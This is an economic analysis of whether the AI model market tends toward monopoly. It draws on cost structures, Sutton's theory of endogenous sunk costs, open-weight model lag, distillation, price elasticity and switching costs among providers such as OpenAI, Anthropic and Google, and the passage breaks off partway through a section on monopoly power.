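Suppose two providers have equally good models. Each spends $10 billion a year on development and $2 to serve each million tokens. Provider A sells 5 billion units of a million tokens, and Provider B sells 1 billion.

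| | Provider A | Provider B | One firm serving everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 5 billion | 1 billion | 6 billion |
| Development cost per unit | $2.00 | $10.00 | $1.67 |
| Serving cost per unit | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Average cost | $4.00 | $12.00 | $3.67 |

At a price of $6, A makes a profit of $10 billion a year and B loses $6 billion. A can spend that profit on a better model, or cut the price to $5 and stay profitable while B's loss grows to $7 billion.

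One firm serving everyone would spend $22 billion, while the two together spend $32 billion, so this market is a natural monopoly. The difference is F however the customers are divided, so any market with these costs and identical products is also a natural monopoly. Whether this matters depends on how large F is relative to the other costs. If the market grew a hundredfold and F stayed the same, a second provider would add less than 1% to the total cost.

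B could also break even without growing. At $6 a unit it earns $4 billion over its serving costs, so it would need to develop an equally good model for $4 billion instead of $10 billion.

Serving costs are higher than the textbook case suggests. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $3.5 billion, mostly on running its models, to generate $5.7 billion in revenue, according to figures from The Information relayed in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). That left a gross margin of 39%, up from 33% a year earlier. Economies of scale could explain the improvement, but so could cheaper chips or a different mix of products.

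OpenAI spent another $8.6 billion on research and development that quarter. At a 39% margin, it would have needed about $22 billion in revenue to cover that, nearly four times its actual revenue. Part of the research budget pays for future models, so a fast-growing company can reasonably run such a deficit for a while.

### How large the fixed cost is

Korinek and Vipra expected F to keep rising steeply. They cite estimates that the computing used for leading models had grown 4.1-fold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about 3.1-fold. Developers had also found that a model's performance improves predictably with computing, which made larger investments less risky. Extrapolating from these trends, Korinek and Vipra thought trillion-dollar models were possible by the end of the decade. Google spent $130 million on Gemini Ultra in 2023, and with 3.1-fold annual growth, a leading model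 trained in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion.

Most models from Anthropic, a leading provider, cost far less than that. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. In Du's data, training American models cost an average of about $2.25 per 10^18 operations, so 10^26 operations would cost about $225 million.

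Using more computing in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, doesn't reliably produce the best model either. Du puts the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, 137 to 149. OpenAI had improved o3 through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts.

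Kaplan's "most" probably excludes the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guesses that Anthropic's biggest models of 2026 used more than 10^26 operations, and that the next one, due to start training in January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27. At the same price per operation, that next model would cost $3.4 billion, back near the old trend. Anthropic may also be unusual. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

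The final training run is only a small part of F. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). About $19 billion of the spending went on research and development (财联社, 2026, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*), enough for more than 80 training runs at $225 million each. Much of the rest of the research budget goes on salaries, experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write) and reinforcement learning. This is why Kaplan can report modest training runs and still call computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

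Algorithmic research is a fixed cost. A provider pays once to find a better training method and can then use it for every customer, so a larger provider pays less per customer. But a method is harder to keep exclusive than a data centre, because researchers change employers and rivals can work out the same idea.

The cost of matching an existing model therefore falls quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the research institute MIRI, compares models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold each year. Earlier work covering only pretraining up to 2023 found a threefold annual fall, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about sixfold. A year after a provider spends $340 million on a model, a rival could match it for about $113 million at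 the threefold rate, $57 million at the sixfold rate, and $6 million to $21 million at MIRI's rates.

MIRI's range is probably too high for a typical model. One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depends on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers made up for weak algorithms with huge amounts of computing, which made the next models look very efficient. Even the threefold rate would cut B's development cost by two thirds if B were willing to stay a year behind.

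A provider with more computing power may get more out of each new idea. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If this pattern is typical, a small rival that copies the leader's methods gets only part of the benefit.

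### Sutton's theory: when spending grows with the market

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why some industries stay concentrated however large they become. A sunk cost is money a company can't recover by leaving the market. Technology determines some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. Companies choose others, which Sutton called endogenous, such as spending on advertising or research to make customers prefer their product.

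A simple version of his model starts with N equal firms that share total sales of S. Each has 1/N of the sales, and its profit margin before fixed costs is also 1/N, since more rivals mean thinner margins. Each firm therefore earns S/N² before fixed costs. If F is the same for everyone and never changes, new firms enter until that profit only just covers it:

N = √(S/F)

With sales of $100 billion and fixed costs of $1 billion, the market has room for 10 firms. If sales quadruple, it has room for 20.

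Now suppose that firms choose F in order to buy quality, and that each 1% of extra quality raises F by γ%. Customers pick whichever product gives the most quality for the money. A firm that improves its product by 1% takes customers from all its rivals, and it will go on spending until the gain equals the cost:

gain from 1% more quality = 1% of 2S(N − 1)²/N³

cost of 1% more quality = 1% of γF

Setting the two equal, and using the entry condition F = S/N², gives:

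(N − 1)²/N = γ/2

The number of firms doesn't depend on the market size, S. If sales double, each firm spends twice as much on quality and the number of firms stays the same. The market has room for two firms when γ is 2, three when γ is 4, and six when γ is 10.

Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. For products with little advertising, such as flour, a large national market could be far less concentrated than a small one, but even the largest markets for heavily advertised products, such as breakfast cereals, stayed concentrated.

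Du provides a rough way to estimate γ for AI models. Across 18 models, a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher price per token. In Sutton's model price rises in proportion to quality, so γ would be 1/0.43, or about 2.3, and the equation gives 2.8 firms. One standard error either way gives a range of 2.4 to 3.9 firms. The sample is small, and the cost of a training run is a poor measure of a company's whole research budget. Still, 2.8 is close to three, the number of providers that took 88% of API spending in 2025, by Menlo Ventures' estimate.

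OpenAI has behaved much as the theory predicts. Its first-quarter revenue roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and its spending plans grew too. In February it told investors that it would spend around $600 billion on computing, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). It had expected to use up $25 billion in cash in 2026 but is now on track to use $45 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

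Anthropic fits the theory less well. Mowshowitz notes that it has raised $141 billion in total and still has $131 billion, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. In Sutton's model, a company that spends less than its rivals loses customers to them, yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during the same period. Evidently some laboratories get much more quality for their money than others. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to cloud companies, which suggests that it doesn't expect to stay ahead while spending so little.

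The theory also assumes that customers agree on what quality is. In a later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton studied makers of flowmeters, the instruments that measure liquid or gas moving through a pipe. These firms spent heavily on research, but different uses needed different technologies, so no firm could take the whole market by outspending the others on one technology. Whether the AI market resembles the flowmeter market depends on how much a model built for one job helps with others.

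### Scope

Korinek and Vipra expect very large savings from using one model in many fields, because the provider pays for pretraining once and then a smaller amount to adapt the model to each field.

Suppose pretraining a model costs $1 billion and adapting it to each field costs $50 million. A provider that serves ten fields spends $1.5 billion, or $150 million per field. A specialist that trains its own model for one field spends $1.05 billion, seven times as much per field. Most specialists will therefore become the general provider's customers, renting its model and adding their own data, as a hospital might do with its treatment records.

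No provider leads in every part of the market. ChatGPT has more than half of web visits, while Anthropic leads in API spending, and its lead is widest in programming. If economies of scope were the strongest force, the same provider should lead everywhere.

One reason may be that adaptation has become more expensive and more important. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were practically identical at predicting text after pretraining, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140.5. The gains came from the later training stages, and Anthropic now uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning. If adaptation in the example cost $500 million per field instead of $50 million, the specialist would spend only 2.5 times as much per field as the general provider. The general provider's advantage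 would shrink less if practice in one field also improved the model in others, which it sometimes does.

Serving every field also takes computing power that a provider may need elsewhere. 财联社 reports that OpenAI shelved several expensive side projects, including its video generator Sora, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked staff to concentrate on the chatbot.

### User data

In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) gives the common argument that the market tends to concentrate because AI systems improve with use, which strengthens whichever company is ahead. More users produce more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users.

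Whether this loop tips a market depends on how much a lead in market share improves a model and how much share that improvement attracts. Suppose a 10-point lead in share brings in enough extra data to make a model 1 point better in blind comparisons, and each point of quality attracts 4 points of share. The original lead then produces 4 more points, those produce 1.6, and the effect dies out. If each point of quality attracted 12 points of share, the lead would produce 12 more points, then 14.4, and so on until the market tipped.

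User data probably gives leading chatbots only a weak advantage. Korinek and Vipra say that it isn't the main source of improvement, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can even favour the firm that is behind, if extra data lose their value fast enough. For example, if a model's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of examples, and a rival with 1 million examples makes errors 10% of the time, a leader with 100 million makes errors 1% of the time. Another million examples each would cut the rival's error rate to about 7.1% and the leader's to 0.995%.

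Usage data did not lock in ChatGPT's lead, though they may have slowed its decline. In May 2025 ChatGPT had 79% of visits to the seven main assistants, and Claude had 1.4%. But in Menlo Ventures' survey that summer, Anthropic was already ahead of OpenAI in business use, and Gemini's share of visits rose from under 8% to over 27% within a year.

A narrower feedback loop could still exist in programming. When someone uses an AI coding tool, the software either runs or fails, which is a much clearer signal than a conversation about holidays provides. Anthropic has the most business from programmers, so it may also have the best evidence of where its models go wrong. Public data isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic leads because of that evidence or because it had the better product first.

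Providers can also buy or generate data. Korinek and Vipra report that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, and that high-quality public text was running out. They also cite an estimate that about 70% of the training data for GPT-5 would be synthetic. Generating synthetic data takes computing time, which favours rich companies over popular ones and makes data one more part of F.

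Saved conversations and preferences make an assistant more useful only to the person they belong to. They help a provider keep its customers but not win new ones, so they can preserve existing market shares without pushing the market toward a single provider.

### Distribution

A company that owns a phone, browser or office program can put its AI assistant where people will find it. An American court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying phone and browser makers to make its search engine the default. Default assistants raise a similar concern, since most people never change a setting that works well enough.

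A bundled product can beat a better one even when customers know about both. Suppose Claude is worth $25 a month per employee to a company, and Gemini is worth $15. The company would buy Claude at $20. If its office software then adds Gemini at no extra charge, Claude is worth only $10 more than what the company already has, so the company won't pay $20 for it. Anthropic would have to charge less than $10, or make Claude at least $10 more valuable to keep its price at $20.

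A free bundled assistant replaces less of a paid one if people use the two for different jobs, or if the bundled one is bad. Copilot comes built into Microsoft's software, yet it had only 0.7% of web visits in October 2026. That figure leaves out its use inside those programs, but people who wanted a general assistant still mostly went elsewhere.

Google has done better with Gemini, which gained most of what ChatGPT lost up to the spring of 2026. So far, bundling has helped a challenger and made the consumer market less concentrated. It could later concentrate the market around Google, which has far more places to put an assistant than OpenAI or Anthropic. But Gemini's decline since June gives reason to doubt that bundling alone would be enough.

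Cloud companies distribute AI models to business customers. A firm that already buys computing from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill without approving a new supplier. Korinek and Vipra worried that a cloud company might favour one model and shut out others, but so far Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude. Google sells it alongside its own Gemini models, presumably because it earns money on the computing either way.

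### Korinek and Vipra's forecast after two years

Korinek and Vipra warn of "natural monopolies in the future" in the abstract of their 2025 *Economic Policy* paper. Their argument relies on the history of digital platforms, where a first mover attracts many rivals, they all lose money for years, and most run out of cash. The survivors then raise prices.

The two economists saw several signs that AI was on this path in 2024. Prices barely covered the cost of serving customers, which left nothing to pay for development. Rising costs meant that a market of any given size could support fewer companies. Some developers were giving up their independence. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. The leaders had also secured much of the available computing, data and talent, and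 could use their own models to build better ones.

They also identified market growth as the main force against concentration, and said it was unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. In 2026 revenue rose faster than costs, at least for a while. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in eight months, while OpenAI's research spending ran at an annual rate of $34 billion in the first quarter, up from $19 billion in 2025.

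The forecast of rising spending has held up for whole companies, though not for most individual Claude models. Prices are now above the cost of serving customers, as OpenAI's 39% margin shows. The advantage of being first has held up worst. In 2023 OpenAI had the strongest model and the most users and revenue, and every force in this section except distribution should have favoured it, but it lost the lead in revenue to a company that began with a small fraction of its customers.

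A shake-out is possible, though, because investors are still paying for the losses. OpenAI raised $122 billion early in 2026 and had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. It used $3.7 billion in the first quarter, and the latest projection is $45 billion for the full year, or about $41 billion more by the end of December. Without new funding, it would start 2027 with roughly $32 billion, less than the $40 billion it expects to use that year.

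## What keeps several providers in the market

A shake-out would leave one provider in control only if nobody else could build a comparable model soon afterwards, or if customers couldn't move to it. Rivals currently match most new models within months, and many customers already pay more than one provider.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag by taking the best one's score and finding when a closed model, which customers can only rent, first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, so a closed model had reached its score by about September 1. Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind.

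Other estimates fall between those two. Epoch AI put the average lag in the first months of 2026 at four months on its index of many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can finish. METR, an evaluation group, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla calculates that closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open models do, and that the length closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, which takes 4.4 months at that rate.

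The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. Public benchmarks can overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it on similar questions. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A company that tries an open model on its own work, which no developer has seen, will probably find a lag closer to the private-benchmark figure than to Raschka's.

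Open models' lag behind closed ones has not shrunk steadily. On the Arena leaderboard (formerly LMSYS), the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero, but a 3.3% lead is about 50 points, which means people would prefer the closed model in roughly 57% of comparisons. Four months later, Kimi K3 entered a different index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in third place, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

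A lag of several months matters only for some jobs. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. In their view, nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's much-discussed R1 model of January 2025. Extracting the total from an invoice doesn't get harder each year, so once an open model can do it reliably, a better closed model adds little for that task.

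Closed providers also catch up with one another. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on Arena, so people would choose the first over the fourth only 53% of the time. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.

xAI shows that a newcomer can match the leaders' models much faster than it can win their customers. Its model ranked third on LMSYS 17 months after the company's founding, and second in March 2026. But in July 2026, more than three years after the founding, only 4% of the firms on Ramp paid xAI. The October figure of 6.3% suggests that this may be changing. Kharazian argues that xAI could repeat Anthropic's rise, because it has a good coding tool, a popular agent and a very large supply of computing power.

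Meta is trying to return. It introduced Muse Wonder in October 2026 and the cheaper Ember in November, which Rike and Buchanan (2026) describe in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* as a model for managing agents. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Wonder 44 points on its index and Ember 36, at about a fiftieth of the cost per task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Wonder's score is not for the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, but on these scores Meta has added another cheap alternative, but not yet a rival at the frontier.

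### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps trailing developers stay close to the leaders. A developer sends a large set of questions to the stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to predict them. At $10 per million tokens, a million worked answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000. Paying experts $20 for each answer would cost $20 million.

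A provider can't fully prevent rivals from training on its model's answers, because those answers are the product it sells. It can ban suspicious accounts or hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is useful training material, but paying customers may want to see that reasoning too.

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

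An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the public evidence somewhat better. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12, and a model that only imitated a teacher would rarely beat it. However, a developer can distil from several teachers, each strong in a different subject, and then add its own training, so these results don't rule out a large role for distillation.

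The lag after the advisory could test whether distillation is the main reason Chinese models stay close to American ones. If it is, and American providers block it, the lag should grow. Raschka's figure of 93 days, from three months after the advisory, shows no sign of this, but Moonshot may have collected its model's training data much earlier.

### Open models, many hosts and low prices

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how businesses buy access to models. Much of its data comes from OpenRouter, whose software can pick the cheapest or fastest provider of a given model. OpenRouter charges customers a 5.5% fee on the credits they buy. It also publishes each model's price and daily token count, which the researchers collected for July 2023 to December 2025.

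Their other source is daily records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, of how many tokens each customer used on each model from July 2023 to June 2025. These records cover more established companies than OpenRouter does, but fewer models, mostly OpenAI's. In 2026, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that uses only the OpenRouter data. It confirms the main results on prices, turnover and differences between models, but the evidence on how individual firms divide their use still comes from the 2025 paper.

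The number of models on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651 during 2025, and the number of companies making them rose from 43 to 85. Nearly all the newcomers entered by releasing open-weight models. The number of companies making closed models has stayed at ten since April 2025.

Open weights also create competition between hosts, the companies that run models on their own servers and sell access. Any company with enough chips can download an open-weight model and become a host. OpenRouter listed 27 hosts in November 2024 and 90 a year later, and each of the 14 most widely hosted open models had at least ten hosts. A customer unhappy with one host can get the same model from another, which isn't possible with most closed models.

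Open models are much cheaper as a result. Demirer and colleagues found that they cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same score on Artificial Analysis's index, after allowing for differences such as age and the amount of text a model can read at once. Hosts also change open models' prices more often, in about 10.5% of weeks when weighted by use, compared with 0.9% for closed models.

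Yet most customers kept buying closed models. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as customers took up xAI's cheap closed model for programming, Grok Code Fast 1. If the benchmark scores captured everything customers cared about, open models should have won far more of them with a discount of nearly 90%. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) lists other attractions of open models, including the freedom to adapt them and more assurance that a rival won't train on the customer's data. Closed models must have advantages that outweigh these for many buyers, such as better support or a more trusted brand.

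### How strongly customers respond to price

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity sold for each 1% change in price. It is hard to estimate for AI models because better models both cost more and sell more, so a simple comparison understates how much high prices reduce sales. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing hosts of the same open model on the same day. Because the model is identical, a host that cuts its price and gains traffic probably gained it because of the cut.

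The estimated price elasticity of demand is −1.11. A host that sold 100 units at $1 and cut its price by 10% would sell about 112 units at $0.90, raising its revenue from $100 to $101. But it would have to pay to serve the extra 12 units, so the cut would probably reduce its profit. The statistical uncertainty is large, with a plausible range from about −0.7 to −1.5. Part of the response to price also comes from OpenRouter's software, which automatically chooses a cheap host.

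This response is weak for identical products. Differences in speed explain some of the weakness, since about 14% of hosts delivered text more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. The result is also little evidence of whether a customer would leave Claude for GPT, because closed models' prices changed too rarely to measure that.

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, Lisk (2026) grouped OpenRouter's models by provider and price tier, then estimated where customers go when one group becomes more expensive. A 10% price rise for an open product increased use of another open product by about 1.3% on average, and of a closed one by less than 0.1%. On these figures, open models compete mainly with other open models, and closed models with other closed models.

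Lisk's elasticity estimate of −0.78 probably understates how much customers respond to a product's own price. At that value, a provider could raise its price and earn more revenue while spending less on computing. Either providers are charging too little in order to grow, or the method misses some of the response. The estimate changes to −1.10 under a different assumption about total market size, but the split between open and closed models remains.

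### Turnover, switching and using several models

The most-used model on OpenRouter usually keeps first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 took about 60% of tokens, and none of them existed in February. Among providers, Anthropic had half of all tokens in early 2025, Google passed it with just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both in late August.

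New models don't necessarily draw users from rivals. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied daily usage on OpenRouter around three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, while use of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became the most used of the cheap, fast models without a visible drop in use of the others. Fradkin concludes that some releases replace older models and others attract new use. Gemini 2.5 Pro also seemed to attract new use, although developers then had only a free version with strict limits.

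Demirer and colleagues found the same with a longer series, including for Grok Code Fast 1, which became one of the most used models within a week. xAI subsidised it and made it free in a popular coding app. On Azure, by contrast, the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 sharply reduced the share of firms using the two models that had been most popular. The method can miss some switching on OpenRouter, which was growing so fast that a rival could lose customers to a new model and still show rising use.

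Customers can easily move from one Claude model to the next because they keep the same provider, contract and software. This protects a provider that keeps improving its models and helps explain how several providers can grow at once.

In the Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of these firms sent more than 90% of their tokens to one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation, with most of these firms trying a second model rather than assigning different jobs to different models.

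Azure sold few models from OpenAI's main rivals at the time, so the second model was often another OpenAI model. A company that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would look like a single-model customer. The figures therefore probably understate how many firms use several providers.

Fradkin's evidence that popular apps use a broad mix of models is compatible with this result, although the two seem to conflict. In the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second, with substantial use of DeepSeek. But an app has many users, so even if a thousand programmers each stick to one favourite, the app as a whole can appear to use five models equally.

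Ramp counts payments, so its data include firms that buy from more than one provider. The share that paid both OpenAI and Anthropic was 16% in January 2026, and the October adoption rates imply that it had risen to at least 44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6%. Part of the increase may come from the apparent break in Ramp's series in May.

Some customers do leave. Each month 4% of business customers cancel, which at a constant rate would add up to 39% in a year, far more than the 11% of companies that had switched providers in Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey. This difference is plausible because cancelling a $20 subscription is much easier than moving a working application. Ramp also reported in May 2026 that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. This figure is hard to reconcile with Ramp's finding that most Anthropic customers still paid OpenAI, unless many firms moved most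 of their work and kept the old subscription.

Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports a more dramatic figure from the software company Databricks. Among more than 10,000 organisations using its gateway to AI models, the share that had used only one provider fell from 64% in July 2026 to 28% in early November. However, Databricks counts every provider a firm has tried since July 20, even once. A firm can therefore move from one provider to two but never back, so the share could not rise among the same firms.

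### Different models for different jobs

A provider can survive without the best model overall if it has the best one for some purpose. In the spring of 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Programmers on coding apps still used Claude more. Fradkin suggests several possible reasons, including qualities that benchmarks miss, Anthropic's brand, and closer integration with coding tools.

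Demirer and colleagues divided usage on OpenRouter into twelve categories, from programming to translation. By late 2025, Google's models led in just over half of them, including marketing. Anthropic led in programming until Grok Code Fast 1 displaced it. Fradkin found that users of the app SillyTavern mostly chose DeepSeek and Claude for role-play and fiction.

Customers also want different amounts of capability. Models used for programming averaged 0.51 on Artificial Analysis's index, while those used for translation averaged 0.32. Translation customers paid about 17 cents per million input tokens, and people writing text to rank well in search engines paid $1.40. About 90% of tokens on OpenRouter went to models that scored below about 0.6, even though the best available model scored more than 0.7.

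This supports the comparison with Sutton's flowmeter makers, who kept separate customers because different uses needed different technologies. The resemblance is only partial, because most leading AI models are general-purpose and can compete in every category. Each category was also more concentrated than the market as a whole. Programming, health and marketing had HHI scores of 3,000 to 5,000, and translation came close to 8,000, which is consistent with one provider holding nearly 90% of that category. Several providers can therefore survive even though a customer with a particular job has only one or two popular choices.

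Price also divides the market. Ramp found that the most capable models' share of business tokens peaked at 53% in August 2026 and had fallen to 45% by its September edition, as some companies made cheaper models the default for their staff. In Databricks' coding tests, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 both solved 89.1% of the tasks, but Opus cost about 32 times as much per task. Two open models, DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3, solved 93.1%.

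### How far open models have reached businesses

Open models exert less competitive pressure in practice than their prices and scores suggest. Ramp estimates their use by counting firms that pay for model-serving platforms, which sell access to many models, including open and Chinese ones. Among firms that pay for AI, 4.5% used such platforms in January 2026, 5.8% in June (July edition) and 6.4% in August (September edition). Among all firms, the August share was only 3.6%.

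Ramp thinks true adoption of open models is even lower, because the platforms also sell closed models. But it could be higher, since a company that runs an open model on its own computers or buys it through its usual cloud provider doesn't pay these platforms.

The firms on these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median firm that pays for AI. Of these firms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so they seem to add open models for particular tasks and keep using closed ones.

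Open models have a much larger share of tokens than of spending. They processed 29% of the tokens that passed through the web company Vercel's gateway in June 2026, up from 11% in April, but received less than 4% of the spending, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). At those shares, a token from an open model cost about a tenth as much as one from a closed model, close to Demirer and colleagues' estimate. Databricks reports a similar rise in open models' share of tokens on the models it hosts, from 7.3% in July to about 33% in September. The share then levelled off while OpenAI was cutting its prices, and was 30.9% in early November.

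Menlo Ventures' *2026* report, published in November, estimates that open models account for 19% of business use and 4% of spending. It estimates that Anthropic received 55% of API spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Although businesses can try more models than ever, the combined share of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from 67% to 86% in a year. The squared shares add up to 4,067, far above the 2,770 to 2,914 for 2025. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, so its estimates should be treated with caution, but the direction of the change matches Anthropic's revenue.

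OpenRouter makes the whole market look more open than it is. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held its top five places, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In the same month, only 6.1% of AI-buying firms on Ramp paid for any model-serving platform. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and nearly half of the tokens in Demirer and colleagues' sample were for programming. The rapid turnover on OpenRouter shows what can happen when switching is easy, but a bank with a two-year contract will switch much more slowly.

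Governments could also limit this competition. Mozilla's report notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Agents and the cost of leaving

In the spring of 2026, Ramp called the cost of switching between models "minimal". That is nearly true for a program that sends a question and receives an answer, since a developer can often change the model by editing one line and rerunning some tests.

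Agents may be harder to replace because they do a series of tasks over time and need more setup. A company might connect one to its email, customer records and payment system, and set its permissions in each. The agent also saves notes about the company's customers and habits. If the provider stores those notes in its own format, the company has to export or rebuild them before leaving, then check that the new agent behaves safely with the same permissions.

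Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on agents and a rival provider offers equally good ones for 20% less. Switching would save $20,000 a month. If reconnecting and testing everything costs $300,000, the company would need 15 months to recover the expense, and new models may have changed the comparison several times by then. If it costs $20,000, the company would recover the money in one month.

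Customers can reduce this switching cost by keeping the notes and connections in their own systems and renting only the model. Better coding agents could also do some of the migration work. But Menlo Ventures reports that agents already account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, so even a modest switching cost would affect a large part of the market.

A shrinking share of firms that pay both OpenAI and Anthropic would be an early sign of lock-in to one provider. In January, Ramp suggested that firms might be trying Anthropic as a second vendor before settling on one, which would eventually reduce that share, but so far it has grown.

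## Whether more rivals mean less monopoly power

Close followers and easy switching make it unlikely that one provider will take the whole market. Many observers go further and conclude that the danger of monopoly pricing has fallen too. Their argument has four steps:

1. Use has spread over more providers.
2. Shares spread only when customers can leave.
3. A provider whose customers can leave can't overcharge them or let its product get worse.
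4. The risk of monopoly power has therefore fallen.

David Sacks reached a similar conclusion in 2025 based on the number of strong competitors, and Goldstein and Salib reach it based on the industry's costs. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* called AI "unlikely to be a winner-take-all market" because big investors would buy into all the leading companies. This suggests several providers will stay funded, but it has little bearing on what customers can demand from them. Korinek and Vipra instead expect a shake-out, after which the survivors raise prices.

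### Spread shares and the freedom to leave

The evidence that the market is fragmenting is mixed. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 76.5% to 56.6% between February 2025 and October 2026, but Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of API spending rose from 67% to 86% in a year.

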